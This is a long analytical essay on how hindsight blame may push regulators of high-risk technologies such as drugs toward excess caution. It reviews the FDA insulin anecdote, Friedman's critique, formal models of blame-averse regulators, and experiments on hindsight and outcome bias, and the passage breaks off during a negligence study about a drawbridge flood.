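# Hindsight blame and the push for more regulation after visible failures in high-risk technology

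## The claim that visible failures are punished and lost benefits are not

Hindsight blame is the habit of judging a decision by facts that became known only afterwards. In high-risk technology, the decision is usually whether to allow a product such as a medicine, a reactor, a driverless car or, more recently, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date). If the product causes visible harm, the press and the public blame whoever allowed it, and legislators often write new rules. If a regulator delays or refuses something useful, the people who would have gained are hard to identify, and the regulator rarely hears from them. Several economists and political scientists have argued that this imbalance makes governments more cautious than the public interest requires. Much of the argument developed around the licensing of medicines, and a story about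 insulin is often used to illustrate it.

In May 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. Until then diabetics had injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cows. Henry Miller, the physician who led the FDA's review team, later described the review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Lilly had tried the product on thousands of diabetics, and Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor balked, saying that if anything went wrong later, people would accuse them of rushing, "and we'll be toast." A month later the supervisor went on holiday, Miller took the file to the division director, and the director signed. The review took five months, when the FDA's average for new drugs was 30.5.

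Miller is the only witness to that conversation, and his wording has shifted over the years. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web essay hostile to the agency, reprints a version from 2000 in which the supervisor agrees that the evidence of safety and effectiveness is compelling and still refuses to sign. If that version is right, his only concern was how a quick approval might look. The outline of the story is easier to check. The US science agency NSF also dates the approval to October 1982 and lists the drug, Humulin, as the first of its kind in the country. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025) repeats the story almost word for word. It is an odd example of bureaucratic delay, though, because the supervisor's objection delayed approval by about a month before a more senior official overrode it, and the drug was still approved roughly six times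 faster than average. The anecdote is evidence of a motive to delay, but it doesn't show how often that motive decides the outcome.

### Good decisions, bad results

A decision is good if it follows sensibly from what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time, so a good decision can still turn out badly. Suppose the evidence gives a drug a 95 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5 percent chance of killing 1,000 people. Approving it saves a net 900 lives on average. But if the unlikely outcome happens, the official who approved the drug must defend that choice to people who already know it killed 1,000.

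How that official fares depends on whether the audience judges how well the official reasoned with what was known at the time (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Miller's supervisor expected outcome accountability.

The FDA uses approval regulation, in which nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has reviewed and licensed it. An official can make a harmful approval, which allows a product that turns out to do more harm than good, or a mistaken refusal, which blocks or delays a product that would have done more good than harm. A lost benefit is the good that a mistaken refusal prevents. The table below adapts the one in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* and adds material from Milton and Rose Friedman's *Free to Choose* (1980), a popular economics book that contains the best-known statement of the argument.

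| | Product would do more good than harm | Product would do more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator approves** | Correct approval. Patients benefit, and the agency announces an achievement. | Harmful approval. The victims have names and families, and reporters and legislators find them. Blame falls on the firm, on the officials who approved, and sometimes on the doctor. |
| **Regulator refuses or delays** | Mistaken refusal. Patients seldom learn what they missed. The firm and a few specialists know, and the public discounts their complaints. Hardly anyone takes the blame. | Correct refusal. Nobody sees the harm that did not happen, unless the product injures people elsewhere. In that case the official may win praise. |

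Many authors call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree on which is which, so the plain names are clearer. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true. An analyst who starts by assuming that the drug is no good will therefore call a harmful approval Type I, while one who assumes that the drug is safe will call it Type II. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* uses the first convention, as does the economist Suraj Malladi, whose *Judged in Hindsight* (2020) models regulators who expect criticism after the fact.

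The Friedmans focus on the two ways a drug official can err. They argue that an official who approves a deadly drug will be named on every front page, while one who refuses a life-saving drug will hear from the manufacturer, whom the public will see as a greedy businessman, and from a few disgruntled chemists and physicians. The patients the drug could have saved are dead, and their families do not know that it could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman calls these "counterfactual deaths" in a passage reproduced in the web compilation *Quotations*.

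The public can underrate the good that regulators do by refusing approval, as well as the harm, because the people a careful regulator saves are normally as anonymous as the people a slow one lets down. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, never approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. President Kennedy gave her an award in August 1962, as a Cato Institute article on the drug recounts. But she became a heroine because the drug had gone on sale in other countries and maimed children there. Without that disaster, her caution would have looked like ordinary slowness. An imbalance between visible and invisible mistakes therefore does not imply that everything invisible counts against regulation.

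### Four claims that can come apart

The argument bundles together four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

1. Knowing the outcome inflates blame.
2. Harmful approvals are more visible than lost benefits.
3. Officials and legislators respond with more caution and more rules.
4. Those rules outlast their reasons.

Psychologists have tested in experiments how outcomes affect blame, and they distinguish several errors that people often lump together as "hindsight". Hindsight bias is judging an outcome, once it is known, to have been more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. A person who accepts that nobody could have foreseen an accident, but still rates the official's decision as worse because of it, shows outcome bias without hindsight bias. Omission bias is judging harm caused by acting more severely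 than equal harm caused by not acting. It would favour refusal over approval even if the public saw both kinds of mistake equally well, provided that people think of refusing as doing nothing. They may not think of it that way when, for example, a regulator takes a product off the shelves, which is plainly an act.

The argument's claim about visibility has drawn a direct challenge, although it looks like the most secure part. Even *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concedes that well-organised, vocal AIDS patients brought officials some criticism for withholding drugs. Malladi contrasts Friedman's view that regulators worry only about harmful approvals with that of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argued in 2004 that patient advocacy had made mistaken refusals much more visible.

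Lost benefits can also be observed abroad, as when a drug is on sale in Britain but unavailable in America. *Free to Choose* quotes the physician William Wardell, who estimated in 1978 that certain beta blockers, a type of heart drug, could be saving about ten thousand American lives a year. Some mistaken bans also have identifiable victims. In August 1973 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned certain spray adhesives, mainly because one researcher's preliminary findings suggested that they caused birth defects. Further research did not support this, and the commission lifted the ban in March 1974. By then at least nine pregnant women who had used the adhesives had reacted to the news by having abortions. *Free to Choose* uses this case to criticize the commission, but it also shows that the harm from overcaution is not always hidden.

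The claim about responses rests on blame avoidance, which means choosing actions to reduce the blame one may later receive, even if the public is worse off. Officials can do this within the existing rules by asking for one more trial, and legislators can do it by changing the rules. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a new drug, but that the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, published the remark in an opinion piece, *The Curse of Too Much Caution*. Schmidt was defending his agency from criticism, and statistical studies of drug approval are better evidence of how its staff responded to the pressure.

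The Friedmans' history of American drug law shows how hard it is to say what counts as an overreaction. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 patients. The next year, Congress required firms to get the FDA's approval for safety before selling a new drug across state lines, and gave the agency 180 days to decide. The 1938 law kept thalidomide off the American market, apart from limited distribution for experimental use. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring proof that a drug works and removing the time limit.

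Proof that a sedative works would not have protected anyone from its effects on a foetus. The bill had grown out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry, where he complained mainly about high prices, and the uproar over thalidomide changed the bill and got it passed. So the 1938 law looks like a lesson from a disaster, while part of the 1962 law looks like a separate project that a disaster helped to pass. A legislature will add rules whether it has learned from a failure or panicked, so we can't tell which happened by counting new rules.

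A regulatory ratchet is the claimed pattern in which each failure adds rules and no later event removes them. The natural way to test for it is to compare industries. The pattern cannot be universal, because the adhesives ban lasted only seven months and *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* itself credits reforms of the 1990s with speeding up approvals. A rule's longevity alone proves little, since it may survive because nobody dares to repeal it or because the danger is still there.

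### Who takes the blame

"Blame" in this literature can fall on the official who approved the product, the legislature that had not acted, or the firm that made it, and the consequences differ depending on who is blamed.

Officials who fear blame can protect themselves by slowing down. Outrage at a company, however, need not lead to a new law, because firms that fear blame can test their products without being required to. After the sulfanilamide deaths, manufacturers began safety tests before sale because they had seen what liability could cost them, and the makers of thalidomide eventually paid tens of millions of dollars in damages. The Friedmans take this as a reason to think that regulation adds little.

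The legislature's position is different again, because its fault is an omission. Before the accident it had no rule, and hardly anyone complained. Afterwards attention turns to the missing rule, and passing one is the quickest response. A reader of an Econlib essay on "asymmetric accountability" pointed out in May 2026 that if governments lean towards inaction, they should be expected to regulate too little as well. The same incentives could then produce too few rules before a failure and too many after it.

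Legislators can also shift blame to public servants. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports a study by the public administration scholars Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan, who found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance; good results brought no matching credit. This gives career officials a reason to avoid attention, whatever the merits of the drug they are reviewing.

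### From Friedman to Hood

Milton Friedman brought the argument to a wide audience in a Newsweek column of 8 January 1973. *Trends* (1973), a notice in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives the column's title as "Frustrating Drug Advancement" and lists it alongside the paper by Peltzman on which Friedman relied. Peltzman had compared the years before and after the 1962 amendments and concluded that the amendments did more harm than good. Friedman went further and proposed abolishing the FDA.

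People in the drug business wrote in to agree with the complaint about the FDA, but they wanted to keep the agency and make it behave better. In *Barking Cats*, Friedman (1973) replied that they might as well ask for a cat that barks. He wrote that most FDA officials were able and public-spirited, but that the pressures on them caused the harm, so better people would make the same choices. *Free to Choose* softens this a little, saying that reform can be effective if it changes the incentives instead of just scolding the staff.

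In *What the media left out in their obit on Milton Friedman*, the journalist Morton Mintz argues that Friedman had the history backwards. He points out that Americans demanded food and drug laws after long experience of patent medicines that cured nothing, and that thalidomide had shown the value of a stubborn reviewer eleven years before Friedman's column appeared. This objection does not refute Friedman's account of the official's incentives, but it bears on how much harm an agency with those incentives still prevents, which reasoning about front pages cannot settle.

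The political scientist R. Kent Weaver broadened the idea in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He lists strategies for avoiding blame, including keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. Politicians will even give up discretion that could have earned them credit.

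Not all of these strategies lead to more regulation. Jumping on the bandwagon after a disaster produces a new law, but politicians can also avoid blame by keeping a question off the agenda, which produces none. In a later paper, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver argues that mutual blame in politics tends to end in stalemate. Anyone who argues that blame avoidance leads to ever more rules has to explain why jumping on the bandwagon prevails over the other strategies.

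In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, finds the same motive throughout government, both in the spin that governments put on events and in the way they design organisations. He does not tie it specifically to technology or safety. He also defends blame up to a point, because it can help to establish who was responsible. This complicates the Friedmans' argument, since officials who faced no blame at all would not be punished for harmful approvals either. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, cautions that analysts often invoke blame and credit as motives without understanding either very well.

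Weaver and Hood were describing government in general, but the popular versions of the argument come largely from people who want less regulation. The Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute publish them, and in 2020 American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprinted the Friedmans' passage as a comment on the Covid-19 pandemic. *Quotations* lists 35 economists who favour looser approval of drugs or medical devices and three who dissent. The list comes from a search for published judgements, not a survey, so it omits economists who never wrote on the subject.

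This affects which stories get told, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. A writer collecting examples of needless delay has little reason to look for officials who suffered for being slow, or for quick approvals that went badly without ending anyone's career. Evidence on those cases has to come from people who were looking for something else, or who counted both needless delays and bad approvals.

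## Models of officials who are judged after the outcome is known

A short calculation turns the Friedmans' point about front pages into a prediction. Suppose an official must approve or refuse a product and cares only about blame. She puts the chance that the product is harmful at p. A harmful product would do harm H, and a good one would bring a benefit B. The public sees, and blames her for, a share s_H of the harm from harmful approvals and a share s_B of the benefit lost through mistaken refusals. Approving therefore exposes her to expected blame of p·H·s_H, and refusing exposes her to (1 − p)·B·s_B. Approval carries the smaller expected blame when

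p < B·s_B / (H·s_H + B·s_B).

If H equals B and the public sees both mistakes equally well, she approves any product with less than a 50 percent chance of harm, which is also the best policy for the public. If lost benefits are one fifth as visible as harm, her threshold drops to one sixth, or about 17 percent. She then refuses every product whose chance of harm is between 17 and 50 percent, although each would do more good than harm on average.

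The bias depends only on the ratio of s_B to s_H, so an agency that nobody watches has no bias from this source, and neither does one that everybody watches closely. A low threshold doesn't prove bias. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, an official who cares only about the public should refuse anything with more than a 9 percent chance of harm. If the benefit is one-fifth as visible as the harm, the threshold falls to about 2 percent.

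Blame changes little for clearly good products. The official with the 17 percent threshold still approves the drug from the earlier example, which had a 5 percent chance of proving deadly. She would refuse it only if lost benefits were less than one nineteenth as visible as harm. The damage comes from decisions about doubtful products near the line between approval and refusal. It is also smaller if she cares about the public's actual gains and losses. If she gives them the same weight as fully visible blame, with H equal to B and lost benefits one fifth as visible as harm, her threshold rises to 37.5 percent.

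To test the rule, a researcher would look at the riskiest products the official approves. If the stakes are equal and lost benefits are one-fifth as visible as harms, a product she only just approves has about a 17 percent chance of being harmful. If her most doubtful approvals went wrong nearly half the time, she would not have the supposed bias. The failure rate of all her approvals can't test this, because most approved products are well below the threshold. It would also count against the rule if patient groups made lost benefits much easier to see and approval became no easier.

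### A regulator with no probabilities

Miller's supervisor wanted to wait on insulin, not refuse it. The expected-blame rule can't represent waiting, because it yields only a yes or a no. Malladi's model produces delay by removing p. The regulator knows the best and the worst that a new product could turn out to be, but not how likely either is. She expects critics to learn the truth eventually and to compare her decision with the best one in hindsight. Her regret is the gap between the two, and she picks the decision whose worst possible regret is smallest.

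She chooses an extent of approval, y, from 0 (a ban) to 1 (immediate approval everywhere). A value in between can mean sale in some places only, or sale everywhere after a delay. Call the value of the status quo v0, the worst possible value of the product l, and the best possible value m. If the product turns out as bad as it can be, her regret is y(v0 − l), which grows as she approves more. If it turns out as good as it can be, her regret is (1 − y)(m − v0), which shrinks as she approves more. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

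y(v0 − l) = (1 − y)(m − v0), which gives y* = (m − v0)/(m − l).

Malladi's Lemma 1 gives this result for products that could be either better or worse than the status quo. The regulator fully approves a product whose worst case beats the status quo and refuses one whose best case falls short of it.

Suppose v0 is 0, m is 40 and l is −60. Then y* is 40/100, or 0.4.

| Extent of approval | Regret if the product is as bad as possible | Regret if it is as good as possible | Larger of the two |
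|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ban) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 42 | 12 | 42 |
| 1 (full approval) | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If the official had to say yes or no, she would refuse, since 40 is less than 60. If she can grant partial approval, she compromises. If the truth about the product will take ten years to come out, an extent of 0.4 amounts to making the firm wait six of those years.

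Malladi allows critics to punish the two mistakes at different rates, which can include the chance that anyone notices. If critics count lost benefits at only a quarter of their size, m falls from 40 to 10 and y* falls to 10/70, or about 0.14. The official now delays the ten-year product by about eight and a half years but still doesn't refuse it outright.

In Malladi's model, partial approval disappears if the regulator knows the odds, because she can then do no better than fully approve products above a cut-off and refuse the rest. It also disappears if nobody ever blames her for refusing, because she then approves only products that cannot turn out worse than the status quo. This is a problem for the Friedmans' account, since an official who fears only harmful approvals has no reason to compromise. In the model, delay is a sign that the regulator fears blame for refusals as well as for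 harmful approvals.

The drawback of ignoring the odds is that the answer in the example is 0.4 whether the product has a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of being good. An agency facing the first driverless cars may reason this way, but it's harder to believe that one with decades of experience with drug trials would. Malladi replies that regulators often do reason from the worst case, and cites a 1981 White House directive that told federal agencies to do so on matters such as the storage of nuclear waste.

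In Malladi's fuller version, firms run costly trials and can hide the failures, and the regulator announces in advance how much approval each amount of evidence will earn. If she also fears hindsight criticism over the cost of the trials, she grants a little approval to firms that show no evidence, which reduces the evidence that better firms need to set themselves apart. Malladi compares the result to regulatory sandboxes, in which financial regulators let new products operate on a limited scale. The regulator may also withhold full approval from a firm that could prove its product superior, because the proof would cost too much.

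Nobody can observe how harshly critics would punish each mistake, so almost any single delay fits some version of the model. The direction of change is easier to test. Delays should shorten when lost benefits become more visible, or when new evidence rules out the worst outcomes. It would count against the model if a regulator with nothing left to learn about a product still delayed the decision, despite knowing the odds well or never facing blame for refusing. Regulators also delay while they wait for information, so the useful cases are those where all the evidence is already in. Malladi points to FDA reviews, but the paper gives a key correlation in Mary Olson's review-time data one sign near the start and the opposite sign later.

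### When refusal hides the evidence

The compromise depends on critics learning the truth even if the regulator bans the product. Malladi defends this assumption by noting that another country may approve the product and that patient groups may bring out the facts. This defense applies to thalidomide and the beta blockers, but not to a product that is sold nowhere.

Malladi doesn't work out this case, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that any use of the product, even a small pilot, reveals its quality, but that after a ban its quality becomes known only with probability q. In the example, the expected regret from a ban is at most 40q, compared with 24 for the best partial approval. The regulator therefore bans the product whenever q is below 60 percent. If critics count lost benefits at a quarter of their value, this cut-off rises to about 86 percent. In general, the cut-off is 1 −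 y*, so the regulators who would have approved least switch to a ban most readily.

If a ban keeps anyone from learning what would have happened without it, it is always the regulator's safest choice, and a pilot threatens her because it might show that she should have said yes. Malladi makes a related point about products that firms never develop because the rules are too onerous. Nobody would blame the regulator for their absence, so she might even have reason to discourage invention.

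These models predict that regulators will treat a product more leniently once it is on sale abroad. Finding this would be only weak evidence for the models, because foreign sales also provide information about safety. A better test would compare products with equally good safety data, where the public could follow the results of some but not others.

### Who is able to complain

The critics in Malladi's model criticise whichever mistake the regulator made, but real critics usually have their own interests. Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) models a regulator whose best-informed critic is the company she regulates.

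In Leaver's model, an electricity company is equally likely to have low or high costs. The regulator should be tough on its prices if costs are low and generous if they are high, but she has only a private, imperfect signal of the costs. Able regulators get more accurate signals. She wants to make the right decision, and she also wants her peers and future employers to think she is able. The company makes it known in advance that it will expose her if she is tough by mistake and keep quiet if she is generous by mistake. Leaver calls the exposure a "squawk".

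To see why this works, suppose that able regulators are right 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent, and that outsiders start with a 50 percent belief that a given regulator is able. If all regulators follow their signals, a generous decision leaves that belief at 50 percent, because nobody learns whether it was correct. A tough decision raises the belief to 60 percent if it proves right and lowers it to 20 percent if it proves wrong. After a tough decision, the belief therefore averages 56 percent for an able regulator but only 44 percent for a less able one, so a less able regulator protects her reputation better by being generous.

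She gives in to this only if reputation matters enough to her. With these numbers, being known for certain to be able has to be worth more than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of a right decision. Even then she is sometimes tough, because if less able regulators never were, toughness alone would prove ability and she would be tempted to be tough.

In this model, the fear of blame makes regulators too lenient towards industry. The Friedmans predicted the reverse because they assumed that different people would complain. Leaver shows that if a critic exposed only mistakes that favour industry, less able regulators would become too tough, and that the bias disappears if critics expose every mistake or none. A drug agency resembles the too-tough case when its harmful approvals make the news but its mistaken refusals do not. If Leaver is right about the mechanism, the agency's weaker reviewers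 would refuse too many drugs to avoid blame and its best reviewers would decide as before, whereas under the expected-blame rule every reviewer would become more cautious.

Leaver tested the model on American state utility commissions, which set electricity prices. Commissioners with short terms have to think sooner about their next job, so they should care more about their reputation. The model therefore predicts that commissions with longer terms will review prices more often when a company's costs are falling, since that is when a tough commission would reopen its prices. The rival theory of regulatory capture, in which companies buy favourable decisions, predicts fewer reviews, because a long term gives commissioners and companies time to build a corrupt relationship.

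Data on 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990 are evidence against regulatory capture. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review for utilities whose costs had fallen most, and with no rise for those whose costs had grown most. The average rise was about 6 points. In the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from 57 percent to about 25 percent, though the difference between the two declines is only weakly significant.

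The records do not consistently show whether a company or the commission asked for a review, so the extra reviews could have come from companies seeking higher prices. But Leaver found that each extra year of term was associated with a fall of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour in household prices, which is hard to explain if companies were behind the extra reviews. Leaver's estimate that this saved a household about $20 a year assumes annual use of some 30,800 kilowatt-hours, which looks far too high. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be under $7.

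Leaver concedes that commissioners with longer terms may also know their job better. But reviews dropped by about 20 percentage points as soon as states cut commissioners' terms, before the commissioners had lost any experience. That comparison rests on eleven states, so the study is stronger evidence against capture than it is evidence that commissioners were protecting their reputations.

Leaver's model also leaves out consumers. *Oust the Louse* (Hauge, Jamison and Prieger, 2011) finds that American utility commissioners are more likely to lose their posts when electricity prices are higher. A commissioner who is generous to the company may therefore risk removal by voters or the governor, which works against the bias that Leaver describes.

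Leaver's model would have failed its test if longer terms had brought fewer reviews when costs fell. Its more distinctive claim, that only the less able officials are biased, is still untested because the data contain no measure of ability. It would also count against the model if officials remained biased where critics exposed all mistakes equally.

### Firms choose what to submit

The models described so far begin after a firm has submitted its product to the regulator. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) also models the firm's decision whether to submit. The firm knows more than the regulator about how promising its product is. It can run up to two trials, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails, and it can submit the product after either trial or give up. The regulator has a higher quality standard than the firm. A promising product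 meets her standard after one success, while a weaker one needs two.

After a single success, the regulator may not know which kind of product she has been sent. If she approved every such product, firms would submit many weak ones, but refusing them all would mean losing the good ones. When promising products are scarce, she approves some and refuses just enough to deter firms with weak products from submitting early. She makes harmful approvals and mistaken refusals even though nobody judges her in hindsight, and she would make neither if she knew what the firm knew.

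The model can represent blame through the regulator's approval standard. Carpenter and Ting suggest that the gap between this standard and the firm's could reflect the demands of a legislature that fears a safety disaster. Raising the standard reduces harmful approvals but increases mistaken refusals.

Firms respond to a strict agency by not submitting weak products, so its approval rate is a poor measure of its caution. An agency that approves nearly everything it receives may be lax, or it may have deterred firms from submitting doubtful products. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials. Firms had submitted about one in six of them to the FDA, and the rest were abandoned or still unresolved.

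The model's most unusual prediction is that as firms get larger, and trials become relatively cheaper for them, harmful approvals should become more common among products with short development but less common among products with long development. A large firm with a weak product can afford another trial, so its early submissions look more credible and the regulator approves more of them. Later in development, a firm's willingness to bear expensive trials impresses the regulator, and smaller firms are the ones bearing them.

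Carpenter and Ting tested this on two sets of drugs approved by the FDA. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured error by the length of the serious safety warnings the agency later added to the labels. For 1,071 later drugs, they checked whether another highly developed country had withdrawn the drug, as had happened with 6 percent. In both sets, error declined with firm size among drugs that had spent a long time in development, as predicted. The predicted rise among drugs developed quickly was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance, and the one clear result came from a group of 18 drugs.

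The evidence supports half of the reversal that the model predicts. The model would have failed if errors among large firms had moved in the same direction regardless of how long development took. The test also defines harmful approvals differently from the theory. In the theory, an approval is harmful if the regulator would have refused it had she known what the firm knew. The data record what went wrong later, so they also count sound decisions that turned out badly by chance.

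In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge firms for reviewing their drugs, and the agency used the money to hire more reviewers and work faster. In all four of Carpenter and Ting's estimates, faster review is associated with fewer harmful approvals, although Miller's supervisor thought a slow review would look safer. Only two of the estimates are statistically significant, and Carpenter and Ting accept that another change in those years, such as better technology for detecting hazards, could be the cause.

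Carpenter and Ting could not test their predictions about mistaken refusals. America eventually approves most drugs that other countries approve, so there are too few lasting refusals to analyse. If every country wrongly refuses a drug, there is no record of the good it would have done. Even Wardell's estimate for beta blockers lacked rigorous statistics, and Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it. They recommend using the length of delays to measure mistaken refusals, though they warn that this is difficult too.

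## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

The expected-blame rule and Malladi's model both assume that an audience judges an official by how things turned out. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, usually by giving people the same story with different endings.

### What people think they would have known

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes giving Israeli students a 150-word account of a historical event or a therapy case, along with four possible endings. One account was about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence presenting one of the endings as what had happened. The sentence was false for three of these four groups. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each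 ending had been.

Among English-speaking students, those who knew no ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57 percent. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that result a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among those who knew no ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 such comparisons. In all of them, students rated an ending as more likely when it had been announced to them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

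Only 2.1 percent of the students who had read an ending called it certain. But on average they rated it about twice as likely as students who didn't know it, and the increase was largest for the endings that had looked least likely. This is bad for anyone who approves products with a small chance of disaster, because a disaster would seem more foreseeable afterward than it was. However, even the least likely ending got a 6 percent chance from students who didn't know it, so extending the pattern to one-in-a-million accidents is a guess.

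Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who didn't know the ending rated this fact's relevance 4.3 on a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Accident investigators likewise read their files already knowing which memo turned out to matter.

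A fair critic of an official's decision would try to ignore how it turned out. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but the probability they gave the announced endings still rose by 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known, it rose by 8.7 points. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had happened.

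Two reviews have pooled the later research. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39. An effect size is the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's answers vary. At 0.39, the average person who knows the ending gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't know it would. The earlier review's correlation converts to an effect size of about 0.35, close to the later review's figure.

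Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events and case histories. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. The average effect of 0.39 may therefore overstate hindsight bias in the real cases with bad outcomes that worry regulators.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. In 2021 Chen and colleagues used 890 participants to repeat the version in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an average effect of 0.60. Pinto found no significant difference in 2024, and in 2025 Seda and colleagues concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. Both failed attempts also examined symptoms of depression, and the atlas does not give their sample sizes.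 These failures lower confidence in Fischhoff's materials, but the successful attempt was large, and the two reviews draw on many other designs.

### The same operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) stated the odds in the cases they described to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

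Baron and Hershey asked twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, they gave the physician an average of 0.85 when a man's operation succeeded and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Each student saw both endings of a case, spaced apart, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. When eight of the students were asked whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no, although all seven had done so.

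Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis. Each person saw only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect size of 1.10. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, an effect size of 0.77. These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although the comparison is rough because the study designs differ so much. The replication used a single case, which may have produced an unusually large effect.

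The physician's and the patient's decisions were rated about the same after a success, but failure lowered the physician's rating more. Officials are in the physician's position because they decide for other people. Still, even the physician whose operation failed scored above zero, so on average people thought his decision more right than wrong. They also held decision-makers more responsible for successes than for failures, contrary to what the literature on blame avoidance would suggest. Because everyone knew the outcome when rating the decision, the gap between ratings after success and failure may come partly from extra credit for success.

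Most participants thought the outcome ought to count. On a five-point scale, their average answer was above 4, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Even those 44 showed the bias, with an effect size of 0.64. An official who asks to be judged on what she knew at the time is therefore appealing to a principle that few of these participants accepted.

### Credit for a useless test

Baron and Hershey's second experiment is relevant to officials who protect themselves by asking for more evidence. In its scenario, a woman has a 5 percent chance of having a curable cancer that is more painful to treat if treatment starts late. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20 percent. An X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers but give a false alarm for 20 percent of women without cancer. By Bayes' rule, even a positive result would raise the chance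 of cancer to only about 17 percent, so the X-ray would add cost and risk without changing the decision.

Forty-one students rated the physician's decision on a scale from 30 to −30. In every version, the woman received no immediate treatment.

| | She turns out to have cancer | She turns out not to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician orders the X-ray, which is negative** | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| **Physician skips the X-ray** | −9.3 | −1.0 |

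The outcome changed the ratings by about 6 points when the physician ordered the X-ray and by 8 when he skipped it. Ordering the useless X-ray raised his rating by 18 to 21 points. In a later experiment with the same cases, the penalty for skipping the X-ray was larger, but the outcome hardly affected the physician's rating when he skipped it.

Most of the students probably didn't work out that the X-ray was useless, and a test looks prudent to anyone who hasn't done the arithmetic. But the public won't do the arithmetic for a drug trial either. If people react to regulators the same way, an official who demands one more trial will get credit for being careful even when no result could change her decision.

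### The city and the flood

Under negligence law, judges and jurors must decide whether a defendant took reasonable care given what it knew before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can put hindsight aside in this way, using 76 Stanford undergraduates and a half-hour recording with slides.

In the recording, a city has built a drawbridge that boats don't use in winter. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge, the river could flood, but an operator on duty could prevent this by raising the bridge. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The precaution is therefore worth its cost only if the chance of a preventable flood is above 10 percent a year. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the bridge.

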